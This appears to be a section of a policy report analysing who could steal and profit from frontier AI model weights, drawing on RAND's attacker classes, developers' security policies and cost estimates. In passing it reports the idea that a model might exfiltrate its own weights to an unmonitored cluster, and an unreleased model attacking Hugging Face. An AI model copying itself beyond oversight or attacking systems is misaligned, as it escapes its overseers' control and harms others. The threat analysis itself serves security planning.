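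## Expert assessments of who would gain from a theft

China has the engineers and, for most purposes, the chips to use a stolen model, but others could steal one too. Experts have looked much more closely at who could steal a model than at who could use it afterwards.

### How RAND ranked attackers

The standard ranking of possible thieves comes from RAND's 2024 study, which defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the definitions unchanged in 2026.

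The last column of the table shows how long the budget that RAND allows for the break-in would pay to rent eight B300s at $35 an hour. Eight B300s are the smallest set that holds a model the size of K3. The column is not part of RAND's ranking.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Examples | What the same sum would rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | One server for 29 hours |
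| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | One server for 12 days |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, and insiders | One server for three years |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 33 servers for a year |
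| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 3,300 servers for a year |

RAND interviewed 32 people for the study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

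The researchers drew up the five classes in consultation with these experts. They also listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and asked how feasible, on a scale from 1 to 5, each would be for each class. The experts then saw the tentative scores, objected to those they thought wrong and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the 38. The final scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, though the researchers overruled anyone whose claim contradicted a known attack.

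Each score assumes a victim with the security of an average technology company, so it overstates an attacker's chances against a laboratory with stronger security. The experts mostly agreed about the three lower classes and disagreed widely about the two higher ones. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the study's lead author says the most optimistic experts told him that standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, and the most pessimistic that nothing physically possible would. He thinks the evidence clearly refutes the optimists and that the pessimists slightly overstate their case.

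The classes measure how well an attacker can break in, not how well it could run the model afterwards. Both abilities take money and skilled people, so they often go together, but there are exceptions. A laboratory employee counts as OC3 because of the access the job gives, and may have no chips. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on hacking, yet nobody has published evidence that it has many AI chips. A cloud company may own thousands of suitable chips and employ no hackers.

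The lower end of the ranking may also be out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI agents of April 2026 made hacking much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, AI help made no statistically significant difference, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. If the newer result applies to a laboratory's defences, a theft that needed ten professionals in 2024 may now need fewer. Agents would help much less with obtaining scarce chips.

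### Who wants the weights, and why

Nevo shares RAND's view of what it takes to run a stolen model. He told Rodriguez that the requirements were "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That is true relative to the developer's costs, but a thief still has to find the money, chips and engineers. Someone with $1,000 can run a K3-sized model for only about a day, and only if it works on the first attempt.

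Nevo says that the lower classes of attacker usually want money or do it for fun, and that doing it for fun is surprisingly common. States, in his account, want commercial secrets or the means to disable something like Ukraine's electricity grid. He worries most about people who would use a model to do something terrible, such as terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchist hackers, and he thinks biology is the field where AI could soon help them most. He cites ChaosGPT as evidence that somebody would try. Someone built this agent on GPT-4 within a month of GPT-4's launch and told it to destroy humanity. It made no progress, and its maker didn't need to steal anything, because GPT-4 was already available as a paid service.

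Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would lose its value once the next generation came out. Nevo thought this loss of value mattered for competition between countries, although a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He thought it mattered much less for misuse, because a model that can help with something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

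He gave that answer in August 2024, and free models have since weakened both parts of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Stealing a model cannot put anyone years ahead if a free model matches it within months. A dangerous ability would also reach everyone in about four months, even without a theft, if open-weight developers kept up and chose to release it. They might not, especially if the ability was alarming.

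Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, gives a longer list of motives. A thief could remove the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development, sell the weights to another state, or publish them for ideological reasons. It could also gain early access to an unreleased model. Banerjee adds that the thief might be the model itself, copying its weights to an unmonitored cluster. Like any other thief, the model would need a server with a couple of terabytes of fast memory, which it would have to rent or hijack.

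Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access. He argues that a country like Russia has too few chips and too little scale to match OpenAI's prices. The measurements of K3 support this view, since a thief who rented the chips would probably pay more to run such a model than customers pay for its output. Banerjee allows one exception, an unreleased model that offered better value than anything on sale, but he expects that its developer would respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief. A public service would also be easy to identify, because the developer could have trained the model to react to a secret phrase and would only need to type that phrase into the service.

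A private service for criminals is more plausible, because its customers would be paying for a model without refusals, monitoring or identity checks. One rented B300 server costs about $25,000 a month, which 128 customers would cover at an assumed price of $200 a month each. If each customer used the model for 90 minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, about eight would be connected at any time. That is roughly the number of agent sessions one server handled in SemiAnalysis' tests. Wages and quiet hours would raise the number of customers needed. The larger problem is competition from people who resell stolen accounts, since they don't pay for chips.

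A thief who sold the weights to a state would not need to run the model. Banerjee thinks a state might pay more than $100 million, but he is unsure the weights are worth that much when free models are only a few months behind. He also assumes only countries racing to build highly capable AI would buy. Those countries are likely to have the best models of their own already, so they would gain the least time from the purchase. The buyer would want to test the model before paying and could never be sure the seller had not kept a copy. But even one per cent of $100 million would repay the whole budget of an OC3 operation.

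Banerjee expects stolen weights to reveal little about how to build the next model, unless the developer trained the stolen model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief could ask the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen training method can improve many generations of models but is useless to someone without chips, data and engineers, whereas stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". This contrast is too sharp for a model as large as K3, because someone without a suitable server and working code can do no more with the weights than with the training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that a thief who cannot use a stolen method might sell it to someone who can, and the same is true of weights.

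### Which thieves the developers plan for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that links security to what a model can do. For example, each company promises to protect a model's weights better if the model could give serious help with a biological weapon. These policies are indirect evidence that the developers think groups other than large states could run a stolen model, because otherwise they would have little reason to guard against those groups.

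Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a standard of Security Level 2+ for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review. RAND's level 2 should stop most OC2 attackers, and the "plus" adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. RAND's levels, and therefore Google DeepMind's standard, depend on how well a thief can break in. Google DeepMind (2025) had explained its concern in an earlier announcement by saying that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards", which is a reason to fear a thief who can already run the model.

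*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the ETO AGORA archive's summary of an older version of the policy, describes a threshold for models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic required protection against theft by non-state attackers for models above this threshold. The standard already excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed it to also exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised.

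Anthropic was therefore planning mainly for smaller groups, which would matter least if only major states could use stolen weights. It may have left states out for other reasons, such as the difficulty of stopping them, but it evidently thought smaller groups could do harm with a stolen model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. When it introduced version 3, it described the original approach as a set of conditional promises to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft once a model had certain capabilities. These conditions depend on what the model can do, not on what chips a thief has.

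OpenAI has been less specific about attackers. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic wanted the company to state, as Anthropic had, which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting it in August after the attack on Hugging Face.

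OpenAI did consider an attacker's computing budget in its worst-case study of gpt-oss, but that study was about people who download a model legally.

### The argument that only major states gain

If running a stolen model were hard enough, most of these thieves would be harmless. Ord's point that a thief still pays for inference suggests this, as does Heim's about the chips needed to serve a whole country. A complete version of the argument would need four premises:

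1. A thief gains only by running the model itself.
2. Running it takes chips and engineers that only a major state can bring together.
3. A few copies are of little use, so the thief must run very many.
4. The cost stays high for as long as the model is worth having.

The simplest objections are that a thief could sell the weights or publish them, neither of which requires running them. The buyer or downloader would still need chips and engineers to run them, though after a public leak one capable group could do the hardest part for everyone else.

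Hyperstack's test on rented H100s showed that the premise about chips and engineers is wrong about chips, at least for running one copy. A thief would have more trouble than Hyperstack, because the newest chips are scarce and a cloud company may ask who its customer is. But as Heim remarked, knowing who uses a chip does not reveal what they run on it. Engineers are a more serious obstacle. A group of ten professional hackers would need to steal the model's code as well, or recruit two to five people who could get a closed model running without it.

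Whether a few copies are enough depends on the task. If a rented B300 server ran eight sessions at once at K3's speed, each completed attack on AISI's simulated network would cost about $70 at Claude Mythos Preview's success rate. One copy is also enough for someone who wants advice on a laboratory procedure. Very many copies matter to a country that wants to speed up its research or give its whole population a chatbot, and the premise is right for those purposes.

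Falling prices are the weakest objection. The price of a given level of ability falls by only about a third in four months, and part of that drop comes from smaller models, which does not help a thief who stole a large one. After four months, a free model should be about as good as the stolen one. Prices would matter more if open-weight developers fell further behind or stopped publishing, because a stolen model would then stay valuable long enough for chips to become cheap.

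The argument therefore holds for large services and for building a successor, but not for uses that need only a few copies. Even for those uses, the argument is still correct that many thieves would be stuck for lack of engineers.

### What each actor could do

The table compares what each actor could do after a theft with what it could already do with the best open-weight model. The comparison assumes that the stolen model is on sale, that the open-weight model is about four months behind it, and that the thief has the weights but not necessarily the code. The entries are judgements based on the cost and staff estimates above.

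| Actor | Levels within reach | Gain over the best open-weight model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Run, briefly | Small, unless someone else supplies the code | Skill and chips |
| Criminal groups | Run, serve a small circle, perhaps adapt | Moderate for attacks on networks, little for fraud | Engineers they can trust |
| Terrorist groups | Run, probably with outside help | Usually small, but the harm could be extreme | Engineers and practical laboratory skill |
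| Private companies | Run, serve and adapt; a few could extend | Moderate, mainly through private use | Lawsuits and detection |
| Smaller states | Run, serve their agencies, perhaps adapt | Moderate for hacking and espionage | Chips for anything larger |
| China | All four | About four months, and a better teacher for its own models | Chips for training |
| Anyone who publishes the weights | None needed | None directly, but everyone with chips gains | Getting the file out |

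Few individuals could both steal a model and run it. The most likely exception is an inference engineer at a laboratory, who may already know the design and could take the code along with the weights. Others might spend most of the four-month lead reconstructing the design. Sperisen and colleagues' result suggests that a novice can already do a good deal of hacking with an AI agent. An agent running on K3 or a paid service is also much easier to set up than a stolen model.

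Criminal groups can afford to run a stolen model, since a month's rent for a B300 server is about 2.5% of an OC3 budget. The leading American models got much further than K3 in the joint British and American test, so stealing one could make a real difference in breaking into well-defended networks. Much smaller models are probably enough for phishing and voice fraud.

Criminals who use stolen accounts already have access to the best closed models. Having the weights would free them from refusals and the risk of being cut off. So far they have mostly preferred to use other people's machines, which suggests that many would rather buy access to a stolen model than run it themselves.

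RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3 because of their ability to attack, which is little guide to whether they employ machine-learning engineers. A terrorist group would need only one copy, perhaps for a few weeks. Its gain would depend on whether the closed model was much better than free ones at the particular task, such as finding faults in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss was worse than human experts at that task. Newer closed models may be better, and a large model's lead in obscure technical knowledge may last longer than four months. Even with good advice, the group would still have to do the laboratory work. But a small gain in the chance of success could matter a great deal because an attack could kill so many people, so the average lag between closed and free models is less informative for terrorist groups than for any other actor.

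Private companies that already host large open models could probably serve a stolen model within weeks if they had its code. Most have no reason to, because they can buy access to the same model legally, and a public service would invite a lawsuit. An AI developer might gain more by privately using the weights to train its own models, since its competitors generally forbid customers to train models on their output. Outsiders would find this use hard to prove.

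Smaller states are better placed. Nevo says that most countries can manage OC4 at most, and an OC4 budget spent on chips would rent 33 B300 servers for a year. At eight agents per server, that is about 260 agents working around the clock, far fewer than in the Hugging Face attack but enough for an intelligence agency with a list of targets. A country such as Russia could therefore gain a good deal even though, as Banerjee says, it could not compete with OpenAI as a business. It could keep its queries secret without a stolen model by running K3 on its own machines.

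China is the only likely thief that could reach all four levels, although its shortage of training chips would slow it down at the fourth. It also has the strongest models of any likely thief. The leading open-weight models are largely Chinese, so the four-month lag is roughly China's own, and stealing a released model would close it only until the next American release. The weights could still be useful as a teacher model for training Chinese models, or to a company such as DeepSeek that wanted to learn how a rival designed its architecture. China should be able to steal the weights. RAND cites a former FBI director who implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

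Publishing stolen weights requires no chips. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu needed only access to a copy. Nevo explains that if a laboratory let 50 employees read the weights and was 98% sure that each one would not leak them, the chance that at least one would do so is still nearly two in three. That assumes each employee decides independently, but RAND's interviewees also agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Banerjee thinks outside activists are very unlikely to publish weights unless hacking becomes so easy that weak groups can break into a laboratory, and that states would avoid publishing weights for fear of diplomatic trouble.

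The effect of publishing the model would depend on who was willing to host it. American cloud companies would presumably refuse, and few people own eight B300s. But hosts in countries that did not enforce the developer's rights could offer it within weeks, and hobbyists would distil it into versions small enough for a gaming computer. Every actor in the table would then gain something for about four months, including the terrorist groups and individuals who could not have stolen the model or run it unaided.

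### An unreleased model

A thief would have more time to benefit from a model that its developer has not yet released. Epoch AI measures the lag from a closed model's release, so a thief who took one three months before its release would have seven months before a free model matched it. If the thief needed three months to get it working, four months would be left, compared with one for a model already on sale.

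Axios' August report shows that unreleased models can be the most dangerous. OpenAI had determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached its critical threshold for hacking, and another unreleased OpenAI model had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A thief with a model like that could search software for flaws before defenders could use the same model to find and fix them. A few copies would be enough for this, so a criminal group or a smaller state would benefit almost as much as China.

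Banerjee expects a developer to respond to a rival service by releasing its best model, but a developer that was withholding a model might be unable to do that because release would give everyone the model's dangerous abilities. If the developer kept withholding it, the thief would have no legal competitor, and could charge for the model or sell it to a state at a price closer to Banerjee's $100 million.

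Far fewer thieves could use a stolen model to speed up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an internal model that makes a company's researchers five times as productive, which a lagging country could steal to catch up. Criminal groups would not benefit in this way, because they do no AI research. A Chinese laboratory would, but the shortage of chips for experiments would limit how much of the fivefold gain it could get. The laboratory would also be left with the older model once the developer moved on to a better one, unless it could steal that too.
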